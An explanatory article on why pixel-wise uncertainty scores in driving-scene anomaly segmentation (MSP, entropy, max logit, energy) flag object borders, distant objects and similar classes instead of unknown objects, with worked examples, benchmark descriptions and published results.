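# Why pixel-wise uncertainty flags object boundaries and ambiguous regions instead of unknown objects in anomaly segmentation

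## How a segmentation network is used to find unknown objects

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel in an image one class from a fixed list, such as road, car or person. Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels of objects that belong to none of the classes a segmentation network learned, such as a dog, a lost suitcase or a fallen crate. Much of the work on it concerns driving, where an unforeseen object on the road is a hazard. A common approach treats the network's uncertainty as the sign of an unknown object. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) note in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, a survey of driving datasets, that some researchers treat the whole task as a branch of uncertainty estimation for this reason. But much of a network's uncertainty on a street scene falls on class borders and on ambiguous but familiar things, and the network can confidently give an unknown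 object a familiar label.

### A dog and nineteen classes

The usual list of classes comes from Cityscapes, a set of street images recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, mainly in Germany. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) defined 30 classes and kept 19 for evaluation, dropping the ones that were too rare. Eight of the 19 are people and vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train. The other eleven are surfaces (road, sidewalk, terrain), structures (building, wall, fence), street furniture (pole, traffic sign, traffic light), vegetation and sky.

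None of the 19 classes is an animal. The Cityscapes label definitions put animals in a group called "dynamic", along with luggage, movable bins and chairs. This group belongs to the void category, which covers pixels that the annotators left out of the classes. Training and evaluation both ignore void pixels, so even if a dog appeared in a training image, its pixels would have no class label for the network to learn from.

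Suppose a dog is on the road in front of the car. At each pixel, the network produces 19 numbers, one per class, and predicts the class with the largest number. It has no output for "none of these", so it must assign the dog's pixels to one or more of the 19 classes, such as person, car or road. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a then state-of-the-art network labelling a tiger "person" with high confidence.

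What counts as an anomaly depends on the class definitions. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) define anomalies as objects that fit none of the classes, so a car in a colour absent from the training data does not count. They acknowledge that the limits of some classes are unclear, for example whether a rickshaw is a car. *DriveOSS* (2026), a dataset for 3D anomaly segmentation, uses a narrower definition that includes only unknown physical obstacles that a vehicle might hit or have to steer around.

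### From logits to an anomaly score

Since the label cannot reveal the dog, methods look at the numbers behind the label. The 19 raw outputs at a pixel are its logits, written here z₁ to z₁₉. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An anomaly score reduces each pixel's logits or probabilities to a single number, with higher values meant to indicate an anomaly. Four scores are common in the literature, and none requires retraining the network.

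**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the probability of the predicted class, maxₖ pₖ. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced it as a baseline for whole inputs, and Blum and colleagues applied it to each pixel. A low MSP suggests an anomaly, so the anomaly score is 1 − maxₖ pₖ, as given in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025). With 19 classes, the MSP cannot fall below 1/19, or about 0.05.

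**Softmax entropy** is H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ. It measures how spread out the probabilities are across all classes, whereas the MSP uses only the highest probability. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches log 19, about 2.94 with natural logarithms, when all 19 classes are equally likely.

**Max logit** is the largest output before the softmax, maxₖ zₖ. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed its negative as an anomaly score.

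**Energy** is computed from all the logits as E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ). Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* with an extra temperature parameter, which is set to one here. High energy suggests an anomalous pixel. Some papers, including *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), drop the minus sign, so in those papers a high value means a normal pixel.

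Energy and max logit are close relatives. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log 19, so −E exceeds the max logit by at most 2.94. The relation to the MSP is more informative. Liu and colleagues show that

log(maxₖ pₖ) = E + maxₖ zₖ

When the logits at a pixel are large, the max logit is high and the energy is low by about the same amount, and the two nearly cancel in the MSP. The softmax keeps the differences between logits and discards their overall level. A small example makes this visible. Take three classes instead of 19, and three pixels with invented logits:

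| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10, 4, 2 | 5, −1, −3 | 9, 9, 2 |
| MSP | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.500 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.697 |
| Max logit | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Energy | −10.003 | −5.003 | −9.694 |

The kind of pixel that looks most anomalous depends on the score. Pixel B has the same logits as pixel A, but with 5 subtracted from each. MSP and entropy therefore score A and B identically, and they rank pixel C, where two classes tie, as the most anomalous. Max logit and energy rank B as the most anomalous and score C close to A.

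Liu and colleagues use the training loss to explain why a low overall logit level should point to an unknown object. Each training step pushes up the logit of the correct class, and since the largest logit dominates the energy, training tends to lower the energy of inputs like those in the training set. This is not guaranteed, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly determine their overall level.

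The last step is to apply a threshold δ. Pixels with anomaly scores above δ go into the mask of suspected anomalies, and the rest keep their ordinary labels. Lowering δ catches more of the dog but also flags more of the street. Liu and colleagues set the threshold using only normal data, so that a high fraction of familiar inputs falls below it. Chan and colleagues need a mask to compare methods, so they pick the δ that best balances precision and recall on the annotated test data, though a car on the road would have no such annotations for tuning δ.

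### The assumption behind the approach

Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic, depending on its cause. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may be equally unsure about both, but the uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary can resolve it, while the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because nothing can.

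Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more training data of the same kind does not remove it. An example is a pixel that covers half a car door and half the asphalt behind it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable training data would remove it. Uncertainty about a dog is epistemic if the network was never trained on dogs, because adding a dog class and a few thousand labelled examples would solve the problem. Kendall and Gal (2017) applied this distinction to per-pixel segmentation in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They state that epistemic uncertainty can identify examples from outside the training data and that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot.

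The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on what one is allowed to change. Two classes that overlap in one measurement may separate once a second measurement is available. Similarly, a sharper camera might resolve a distant shape that no number of blurry images could. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also argues that researchers use the two terms inconsistently and for more concepts than two terms can cover.

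A single softmax output does not separate the possible causes of uncertainty. Equal probabilities for "person" and "pole" may mean that the pixel is a blur that could be either, or that it shows a kind of object absent from the training data. MSP and entropy give the same score in both cases. Max logit and energy measure how strongly the network responds rather than how it divides its probability, so the vocabulary of uncertainty fits them less neatly, but each is still a single number with several possible causes. Methods that compare several sampled models, such as Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, are designed to isolate the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

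This approach assumes that anomalous regions will have high uncertainty, which Chan and colleagues describe as an intuition. The probabilities don't have to be accurate for this assumption to hold. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. They still argued for the MSP because unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower confidence than correctly classified familiar ones, even when both values are high, and thresholding requires only a ranking.

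That ranking is harder to get right in segmentation. A whole-image detector has to rank a strange image above ordinary images, while a pixel-wise detector has to rank the dog's pixels above those of every kerb edge, distant cyclist and fence half hidden by a hedge, often in the same picture. The ranking can fail in two ways.

A segmentation network can be uncertain about pixels that belong to known classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues describe the basic case for whole images, where a classifier has low confidence because the exact class is hard to determine, even though the picture contains nothing unfamiliar. In an anomaly mask, uncertain pixels from known classes are false alarms.

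The network can also be confident in its prediction for unknown pixels, as when it labeled the tiger a person, and the mask then misses them. Chan and colleagues consider this overconfidence common enough that it can rule out using uncertainty to find anomalies at all.

Lowering the threshold δ to catch missed objects also adds false positives. If the network labels an unknown dog fairly confidently, the dog gets a low anomaly score, and δ has to drop below that score to detect it. The mask then also includes every pixel of a known class that scores higher than the dog.

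### How benchmarks measure success

Two of the standard metrics do not require choosing a single δ in advance. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the method flags. Average precision (AP), which some papers call AUPR or AuPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall as δ varies. AP depends heavily on how rare anomalies are. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, a detector that assigns scores at random has an AP roughly equal to the share of anomalous pixels. Based on the pixel counts in Chan and colleagues, that share is about 0.3% on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found and about 14% on RoadAnomaly21, two benchmarks described below. An AP of 20% would therefore be a strong result on Fishyscapes Lost and Found but a poor one on RoadAnomaly21.

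FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that a method flags when δ is low enough to find 95% of the anomalous pixels. Lower is better. The metric emphasizes safety because it fixes the miss rate at 5% and measures the resulting false alarms. Liu and colleagues use the same name for the share of unknown images that pass as normal when 95% of normal images do. This reverses the roles of normal and unknown, so their figures are not comparable with those from segmentation.

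Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well the network segments the classes it was trained on. For each class, it divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number of pixels that either the prediction or the annotation assigns to that class, and it averages the results over all classes. Blum and colleagues report mIoU alongside AP and FPR95 because a method that finds anomalies but makes the segmentation much worse would be of little use.

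All three count pixels, so one large animal near the camera outweighs dozens of small objects. Chan and colleagues therefore also count components. A component is a group of connected pixels, including diagonal neighbours, and counts as one region whatever its size. An annotated component counts as found if the predicted mask overlaps it by more than a set fraction. A predicted component counts as a false alarm if too small a share of its pixels lies on real anomalies. The component-wise F1 score combines missed components and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, which Chan and colleagues average over overlap fractions from 0.25 to 0.75.

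### The datasets

Six datasets supply most of the evidence, and they differ in ways that affect what a score means.

Fishyscapes Lost and Found consists of real photographs. It builds on *Lost and Found* (2016), a set of more than 2,000 annotated stereo frames showing small hazards on the road, such as lost cargo. Blum and colleagues labelled the full scene around the objects and removed sequences where the hazards were children or bicycles, because both are familiar from Cityscapes. This left 100 validation and 275 test images.

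For Fishyscapes Static, the same researchers pasted objects such as dogs, sofas and aeroplanes into Cityscapes validation images and added synthetic fog to some of them. The dataset has 30 public images and 1,000 hidden ones.

StreetHazards comes from a driving simulator. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues placed 250 different 3D models in its towns and rendered 1,500 test images, so the models' lighting and perspective match the scene. The network trains on 12 simulated classes, not on Cityscapes.

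BDD-Anomaly, by the same researchers, holds out familiar kinds of objects instead of adding strange ones. They took real driving images from the BDD100K dataset, treated motorcycles, trains and bicycles as anomalies, and moved every image containing one into an 810-image test set. For both datasets, they compute the metrics for each image and then average them, rather than pooling all pixels.

RoadAnomaly21 is the general track of the benchmark by Chan and colleagues. It contains 100 images from the web with 26 types of anomalous object, which may appear anywhere in the image and fill between 0.5% and 40% of it. Background items such as mountains, water and street lights are labelled void.

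RoadObstacle21, the companion track, has 327 images with 31 types of object, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on road surfaces that range from clean asphalt to snow. The evaluation covers only the road and the objects on it, and everything beyond the road is labeled void.

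## Why softmax scores rise at borders, in the distance and between similar classes

In a street scene that contains nothing unknown, the pixels with the highest MSP and entropy scores tend to lie along the outlines of familiar things. Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, compared seven ways of scoring pixels, and class borders stood out in every example output. Newer systems still have the problem. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) lists false positives, particularly around object boundaries, among the field's main problems. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) uses foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data, but still reports thin false alarms along the edge of the road, which appear because the predicted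 road area stops a few pixels short of kerbs and guardrails.

### What happens at a border

In a row of pixels that runs from the road onto a parked car, the road logit is the largest of the 19 at one end and the car logit is the largest at the other. Somewhere in between, the largest logit must change from road to car. Where the two tie for largest, the MSP is at most 0.5 and the entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69, however well the network has learned both classes. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) attributes the higher anomaly scores of border pixels, compared with the pixels around them, to this change of class.

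A network could give a high probability to "road" at one pixel and to "car" at the next. The two probabilities would then be equal only at a point between the pixels, and the exchange between classes would leave no visible mark. In practice, three other causes spread the exchange over several pixels.

Some pixels along the edge of a car cover both paint and asphalt. As a result, softmax uncertainty is often high at object boundaries, where no single label is certain, rather than at the anomalies (*Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, 2021). The Cityscapes labelling rules also mix classes. Cordts and colleagues told annotators to treat a hole in an object as part of the object, so pavement visible through a fence is labelled "fence".

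Two people who trace the same car will not draw the same outline. Suppose pixels just outside the car's edge are labeled "car" in 30% of similar training cases and "road" in the other 70%. The training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match those frequencies, which gives an MSP of 0.7. Training on another hundred thousand images with the same labeling inconsistency would not change that value.

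To measure how closely annotators agree, Cordts and colleagues had 30 images labeled twice by different people. The labels matched on 96% of pixels, or 98% after leaving out pixels that either person had marked as void. The remaining 2%, which includes disagreements about class as well as outlines, amounts to about 40,000 pixels in a 2048 by 1024 Cityscapes image. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the hazards in *Lost and Found* fill 0.11% of the image on average, or about 2,300 pixels at that size.

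Some of this disagreement comes from annotators' effort and instructions and has little to do with image clarity. In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026), only about a third of annotators drew careful contours when the object was plainly visible, and results varied widely even in clear water. *That Label's Got Style* (2023) treats differing opinions about an object's boundary as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. It also warns that uncertainty estimates can pick up "label style", such as whether the instructions called for detailed or quick outlines. Cityscapes is probably less affected than most datasets, since in-house annotation and quality control took more than an hour and a half per image.

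Many segmentation networks compute their logits on a grid much smaller than the image. The network that Jung and colleagues used works at one eighth of the image's width and height, so a Cityscapes image becomes a grid of 256 by 128 cells, each covering 64 pixels. Both architectures compared by Angus and colleagues fill in the pixels between cell centres by bilinear interpolation just before the softmax, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the logits in the four nearest cells. A pixel between a road cell and a car cell therefore gets a blend of their logits, even if the network is certain about both cells.

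Cordts and colleagues ran a control experiment to measure how much accuracy is lost on a coarse grid. They shrank the true annotations by majority vote among neighbouring pixels, enlarged them again and scored the result as if it were a prediction. The mean IoU was 97.2% at half size, 95.2% at a quarter, 90.7% at an eighth and 75.4% at one thirty-second. The original labels were perfect, so the whole loss comes from the reduced resolution. A real network may lose less, because interpolated logits can place a border inside a cell, which a majority vote cannot do.

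Mixed pixels and uneven outlines come from the data, and the coarse grid comes from the network. The top-scoring class changes at a border because the task allows only one label per pixel. More training images of the same kind would remove none of these causes, so the uncertainty from mixed pixels and uneven outlines is aleatoric in the usual sense. The uncertainty from interpolation doesn't fit well as either aleatoric or epistemic, since the image may show the edge sharply and the network may have seen thousands of similar edges.

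Finer features reduce errors at borders but don't eliminate them. *SegFix* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) counted the mislabelled pixels of three networks on the Cityscapes validation images by their distance from the nearest border. For all three, including HRNet, which keeps its features at a quarter of the image size, the count fell steeply with distance, and many of the errors lay within about five pixels of a border. Using the true annotations to replace each border pixel's label with that of a nearby interior pixel raised mIoU by about three points for every network, for example from 79.5% to 82.4% for DeepLabv3.

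These are counts of errors, and a network can be wrong without being uncertain. But errors and uncertainty do seem to coincide at borders. Angus and colleagues trained one variant with a separate output for its confidence, and that output mostly learned to highlight class borders, which they attribute to the frequent errors there.

### The four scores at a border and on an unknown object

An example with 19 classes and four pixels compares the scores at a border with those on an unknown object. The logits are invented, and every logit not listed is zero. One pixel lies in the middle of the road. Two lie on the border between road and car. In one of these, the road and car logits have both fallen to 5, and in the other, both have stayed at 9. The last pixel belongs to an unknown object that the network labels "road".

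| | Road interior | Border at 5 | Border at 9 | Unknown object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits above zero | 10 | 5, 5 | 9, 9 | 6, 1 |
| MSP | 0.999 | 0.473 | 0.499 | 0.953 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.009 | 1.020 | 0.704 | 0.321 |
| Max logit | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Energy | −10.001 | −5.749 | −9.694 | −6.048 |

The MSP is about 0.5 at both borders and 0.95 on the object, so both borders score as more anomalous than the object. Entropy gives the same order. Whenever the network gives an unknown object a label with a probability above 0.5, the object has a higher MSP than any pixel where two classes tie for the highest probability.

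Max logit correctly ranks the border at 9 as much more normal than the object. But it ranks the border at 5 as more anomalous than the object, the same error as the softmax scores.

Energy agrees with max logit on both borders, but its mistake is smaller when the tied logits are 5. Energy sums over all classes, so a second logit equal to the first adds log 2 to the total. It therefore ranks this object above a tied border as long as the tied logits are above about 5.3, while for max logit they must be above 6.

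### Does max logit hand over cleanly between classes?

Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that max logit flags fewer border pixels than the MSP. They suggested that confidence dips where two classes meet, but the largest logit can stay the same if one class takes over from the other, which they call a "hand-off". This happens at the border at 9 in the example, where the car logit has already risen by the time the road logit starts to fall, so the maximum hardly changes.

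Nothing in the training loss guarantees this. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. When the correct class is one of two tied classes, the loss is 0.75 if both logits are 5 and 0.69 if both are 9. This difference is small, so training does little to keep both logits high.

Interpolation can produce either border. Suppose one cell of the coarse grid has a road logit of 10 and a car logit of 0, and the next cell has the reverse. Halfway between them, both logits are 5. If the grid is one eighth of the image size, there are eight pixels between the two cell centres. The middle two have an MSP of 0.74 and a max logit of 5.6, so both scores rank them as more anomalous than the object in the table, even though the network was sure of both cells.

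Suppose the classes overlap more, so that the road logit falls from 10 to 8 while the car logit rises from 8 to 10, and both are 9 at the midpoint. The max logit never drops below 9, so none of the eight pixels gets a higher anomaly score than the object. With the MSP, which is at most 0.85 across the whole stretch, all eight do. The overlap that keeps the max logit high across the border therefore widens the band of false alarms for the MSP.

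The hand-off can also fail because classes differ in their usual logits. Jung and colleagues plotted the max logit for each predicted class on Fishyscapes Static and found that each class has its own range. Unknown objects that the network labels "road" can have higher max logits than real trains. Where a road meets a train, the maximum must therefore fall to the train's level even if the hand-off is perfect, and the whole interior of the train may look more anomalous than the unknown object. They corrected for these ranges by standardising the logits for each class but still needed a separate step for borders, so the hand-off was incomplete, at least in their network.

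*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), a thesis that reports the same experiments as Hendrycks and colleagues, explains the milder borders differently. It notes that logits have a wider range than probabilities and better preserve the differences between classes. It argues that interpolating logits up to full size therefore gives sharper borders than interpolating probabilities, which blurs them.

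Whether this applies depends on whether the network interpolates before or after the softmax. If the network in the example took the softmax first and interpolated the probabilities, the MSP would fall in a straight line from 0.999 to 0.5 at the midpoint. All eight pixels would then outrank the object, compared with two when the network interpolates the logits. But the networks that Angus and colleagues tested interpolate before the softmax. Their MSP and max logit come from the same interpolated logits, so the blurring of probabilities cannot explain why the two scores differ. The two explanations are compatible, and each source presents its own only as a possibility.

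Score maps from Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that max logit gives borders milder anomaly scores than the MSP does. The maps mark the top 10% of scores in several test scenes. Both methods mark many outlines of known objects, but max logit marks fewer of them and more of the anomalous object. The 10% cutoff makes both methods look worse than they are. Anomalies fill 0.83% of the average BDD-Anomaly image, so on such an image more than nine tenths of the marked pixels would be false alarms even for a perfect score. The maps still show that, for both methods, the highest-scoring familiar pixels include those at borders.

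The same figure includes an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and gives a high score where the copy is poor. It does not assign pixels to classes, and its maps lack the boundary effects of the other two methods, which fits the view that competition between classes causes those effects. However, it was no better as a detector, because it failed to distinguish the anomalies from the rest of the street.

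### Distance and size

Kendall and Gal observed in 2017 that aleatoric uncertainty rises on object boundaries and far from the camera. They trained a segmentation network on CamVid, a set of road scenes with 11 classes, and had it predict how much random noise to add to each logit. Averaging the softmax over many noisy copies of the logits flattens the probabilities where the noise is large. This reduces the loss at pixels that the network would otherwise get confidently wrong, so the network learns, without any uncertainty labels, to predict more noise where the class labels are hard to predict.

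The observation about distance rests on example images, which were only 360 by 480 pixels and so had very few pixels for anything far away. Kendall and Gal saw a similar pattern in networks they trained to estimate depth, where aleatoric uncertainty was greater at large depths, on reflective surfaces and where one object hides part of another.

Much of the distance effect may be the border effect on a smaller object. An object five times as far away is one fifth as wide in the image, but the uncertain band along its outline does not get thinner, because its width depends on the grid and the annotators. Yuan and colleagues found many of the errors within five pixels of a border. A five-pixel band inside the outline of a square object covers 19% of the object when it is 100 pixels wide, 75% when it is 20 pixels wide and all of it at 10 pixels, so a distant car can lie entirely within the band.

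The shrinking experiment by Cordts and colleagues fits this account. They also computed a version of IoU that covers only people and vehicles and gives small ones as much weight as large ones. When they reduced the true annotations to one eighth, this version was 82.8% and ordinary IoU was 90.7%. At one thirty-second, the figures were 53.7% and 75.4%.

Nekrasov, Shen and Reid (2018), in *Diagnostics in Semantic Segmentation*, measured how uncertainty varies with size and distance from the border. They ran DeepLab-v3 and ResNet-38 on the validation images of Cityscapes and of PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. They used two measures of uncertainty, both between 0 and 1. Relative entropy is the softmax entropy divided by its maximum, which is log 19 for Cityscapes. Relative probability is the second-highest class probability divided by the highest, so it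 equals 1 at a tie. In the example above, relative probability is 1 at both borders and 0.007 on the unknown object.

Nekrasov and colleagues sorted the objects of each class into five groups by pixel count, from the smallest 10% to the largest 10%. The networks were less certain about small objects and about unusually tall or wide ones. Uncertainty also fell with distance from the nearest border on both datasets. The researchers attribute the effect of size to the border, since the average pixel of a large object lies further from its edge.

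That explanation is plausible, but the measurements do not isolate it, because size and distance to the border vary together. The published plot of uncertainty against size also uses PASCAL VOC, while the Cityscapes plots cover shape and distance to the border. Size in pixels is an imperfect measure of distance from the camera, because a nearby traffic light can fill fewer pixels than a bus at the end of the street.

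Another experiment by Nekrasov and colleagues suggests that distant objects are hard partly because the camera records little detail and partly because the network handles small objects poorly. They took 19 images from PASCAL VOC that each contained a single small car or bottle, cut out a square of 64 by 64 pixels around the network's strongest response, enlarged it four times and ran the same network on the result. The share of car pixels that the network labelled correctly rose from 41% to 75%, and the share of bottle pixels from under 1% to 40%. Enlarging an image adds no information, so the original pixels often contained enough to recognise the object, but the network failed to use it at that scale. The sample is tiny, and the experiment measured accuracy instead of uncertainty.

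Poor visibility has a similar effect to distance. In a Cityscapes scene from Angus and colleagues, entropy is high over most of the far end of the road and a stretch in the shade of a building. They suspect that shadows, distant objects and partly hidden ones help explain why detection methods do worse on pixels than on whole images. A shadow can disrupt thousands of pixels without changing what the image shows overall. They contrast this with a flooded road, which the network labelled "road" with low entropy.

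### Similar classes

Two classes can get similarly high logits across a whole object, as well as at a border where two surfaces meet. If a network gives every pixel of a van a "car" logit of 9 and a "truck" logit of 9, each pixel has the same four scores as the border at 9 in the table. The MSP and entropy then flag the entire van. This false alarm is harder to recognise than one at a border, because it has the size and shape of a real object.

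Hendrycks and colleagues proposed max logit mainly for this situation. When two classes match equally well, softmax gives each at most half the probability, but both logits can still be high. They tested the idea on whole images using AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores as more anomalous than a random familiar one. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, max logit and the MSP scored almost the same, at 90.2% and 90.1%. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, max logit reached 85.8% and the MSP 76.0%, as would be expected if similar classes caused the gap. However, the gap was only two points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the number of classes doesn't reliably predict the size of the benefit.

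Nineteen classes are few by comparison, but several of them are close neighbours. Cityscapes separates road from sidewalk, wall from fence and vegetation from terrain. The definitions that Cordts and colleagues gave their annotators sometimes turn on small details:

- Someone standing beside a bicycle is a "person" if both legs are on the same side of it, while someone riding it is a "rider".
- A kerb belongs to "sidewalk", although "terrain" may also include a kerb next to it.
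- Ivy on a building is "building", and a hedge in front of it is "vegetation".

At a distance or in poor light, the detail that decides the label may not be visible.

When a network picks the wrong label, the right one is often its second choice. Nekrasov and colleagues measured this on Cityscapes. DeepLab-v3's class-averaged accuracy was 86.4% when only its first choice counted and 94.8% when its second choice also counted, so the second choice recovered about three fifths of the errors.

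They also divided errors by type. In mislocalisation, the predicted label is wrong at that pixel but correct somewhere within a small square around it. The remaining errors were confusions between similar classes, such as two vehicles, or between dissimilar ones. On Cityscapes, the network was most uncertain, as measured by relative entropy, when it confused similar classes, closely followed by mislocalisation. This was so even though most of the classes they examined were confused more often with dissimilar classes than with similar ones.

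Known classes can also score highly because they look unusual, even when no other class among the 19 resembles them. Angus and colleagues ran a network trained on Cityscapes on road scenes from India and found higher average entropy for the same classes. They attributed this to differences in buildings and road infrastructure. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that Mask2Anomaly, a method that classifies whole segments, still raises false alarms on visually distinctive but normal regions such as trees and sky.

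### When it is unclear whether an object is unknown

For some objects, whether a high score counts as a false alarm depends on how someone defined the classes. Cordts and colleagues label a van a "car" if the driver's cabin and the cargo space form one continuous body, and a "truck" if the cargo body is separate. Many people would not make this distinction. If a network is uncertain about it and flags the van, the benchmark counts that as an error because the van is still a known object.

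A caravan looks much like a van from behind, but it fits none of the 19 classes that Cityscapes uses for evaluation. The dataset defines classes for caravans and for trailers that are not attached to trucks, but leaves both out of those 19. If a network splits its probability between "car" and "truck" for a caravan, it produces the same scores as for the van, and no function of the 19 logits alone could tell the two apart.

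In their tests on the Indian road scenes, Angus and colleagues treated cars as known and auto-rickshaws as unknown. In one of their examples, both networks labelled an auto-rickshaw as a car, with entropy similar to that of the real cars around it. This is a missed anomaly under their rules, but someone who considers an auto-rickshaw a kind of car would call the label correct.

StreetHazards has the most clearly disputable cases. One of its 12 training classes is "vehicle", but the inserted anomalies that Hendrycks and colleagues list include fire trucks, military trucks, tractors, motorcycles and trailers. These objects may look quite unlike the vehicles in the training towns, which is a reason to flag them. But a network that confidently labels a fire truck "vehicle" is correct, and the benchmark still counts every one of those pixels as a miss.

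## What boundary false alarms cost and how benchmarks count them

Border pixels make up a small part of a street image, but anomalous pixels usually make up an even smaller part. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the anomalous pixels and wrongly flags 5% of the normal ones. In the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Chan and colleagues count 0.23% of pixels as anomalous and 81.13% as normal, and the rest are void. The precision is therefore

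0.95 × 0.23 / (0.95 × 0.23 + 0.05 × 81.13) ≈ 0.05

About 19 of every 20 flagged pixels are false alarms. On RoadAnomaly21, where 13.83% of pixels are anomalous and 82.17% are normal, the same detector has a precision of about 76%. Its false positive rate is 5% on both datasets, because that rate is only the share of normal pixels that are flagged.

Even a very thin band along the class borders can do this much damage. A Cityscapes-sized image with the same proportions of anomalous and normal pixels as Fishyscapes Lost and Found has about 4,800 anomalous pixels. Suppose its class borders are four times as long in total as the image is wide, and a band one pixel wide on each side of them scores higher than the unknown object. These bands have about 16,400 pixels together, or 1% of the normal pixels. Even if every other normal pixel scores lower than the object, the AP is only about 12%. In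 an image of the same size with RoadAnomaly21's proportions, the AP would be 83% with the same bands.

### Results for MSP, entropy and max logit

The table shows how the basic scores perform with a single network and no extra training on outliers. The Fishyscapes results come from Blum and colleagues, those for StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the last two rows from Chan and colleagues. The final column gives the AP of random scores. The StreetHazards value there is based on pixel counts from Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*. All values are percentages.

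| Dataset | Score | AP | FPR95 | AP of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, test | MSP | 1.8 | 44.8 | 0.3 |
| | Entropy | 2.9 | 44.8 | 0.3 |
| Fishyscapes Static, test | MSP | 12.9 | 39.8 | 2.5 |
| | Entropy | 15.4 | 39.8 | 2.5 |
| StreetHazards | MSP | 6.6 | 33.7 | about 1 |
| | Max logit | 10.6 | 26.5 | about 1 |
| BDD-Anomaly | MSP | 3.7 | 24.5 | about 1 |
| | Max logit | 5.4 | 14.0 | about 1 |
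| RoadAnomaly21 | MSP | 28.0 | 72.0 | about 14 |
| RoadObstacle21 | MSP | 15.7 | 16.6 | 0.3 |

On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found test images, an MSP or entropy threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels also flags almost half of the normal ones. At that threshold, only about one in 160 flagged pixels is anomalous.

MSP and entropy have the same FPR95 there but different APs. This is likely because the threshold for 95% recall falls among pixels that the network labels with high confidence, where both scores rank pixels in nearly the same order. The two rankings differ more on uncertain pixels, which affect AP more.

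RoadAnomaly21 has both the highest AP and the worst FPR95 in the table. Its AP of 28% is only twice what random scores would give, while the AP of 1.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found is six times what they would give. The networks also differ between benchmarks, so comparisons across rows are rough.

Max logit beat MSP on both datasets where Hendrycks and colleagues compared them. On BDD-Anomaly, it reduced FPR95 from 24.5% to 14.0%, but AP rose only from 3.7% to 5.4%. Its AUROC was high, at 92.6%, but AUROC, like FPR95, ignores how rare anomalies are. Blum and colleagues rank methods by AP for this reason.

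Counting components gives a similarly poor result for MSP. Chan and colleagues report that, with a required overlap of 50%, MSP found 29 of 262 annotated components on RoadAnomaly21 and produced 714 false ones. On RoadObstacle21, it found 62 of 388 and produced 1,503 false ones. On both datasets, that is about 24 or 25 false components for each one found. Lowering the required overlap to 25% reduced the false components only to 681 and 1,494, so most of them were not real objects with slightly inaccurate outlines.

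Newer methods have far lower false positive rates than MSP, whose FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 is 16.6%. *OoDDINO* (2025) adds an object-level stage to existing detectors, and it lowered the FPR95 of one of them, RPL, from 0.6% to 0.06% on this dataset. Even low rates can produce many false alarms for each correct detection, because only 0.12% of the dataset's pixels are anomalous and 39.08% are normal. At 95% recall, these rates correspond to a precision of about 33% for RPL alone, 83% with the added stage, and below 2% for MSP.

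### Rules that hide or expose border errors

Benchmarks don't penalize a method for flagging void pixels. These make up about 4% of pixels on RoadAnomaly21, 19% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images and 61% on RoadObstacle21, where everything beyond the road is void. A false alarm on the boundary between a building and the sky therefore isn't counted on RoadObstacle21, and one along a kerb is counted only on the road side.

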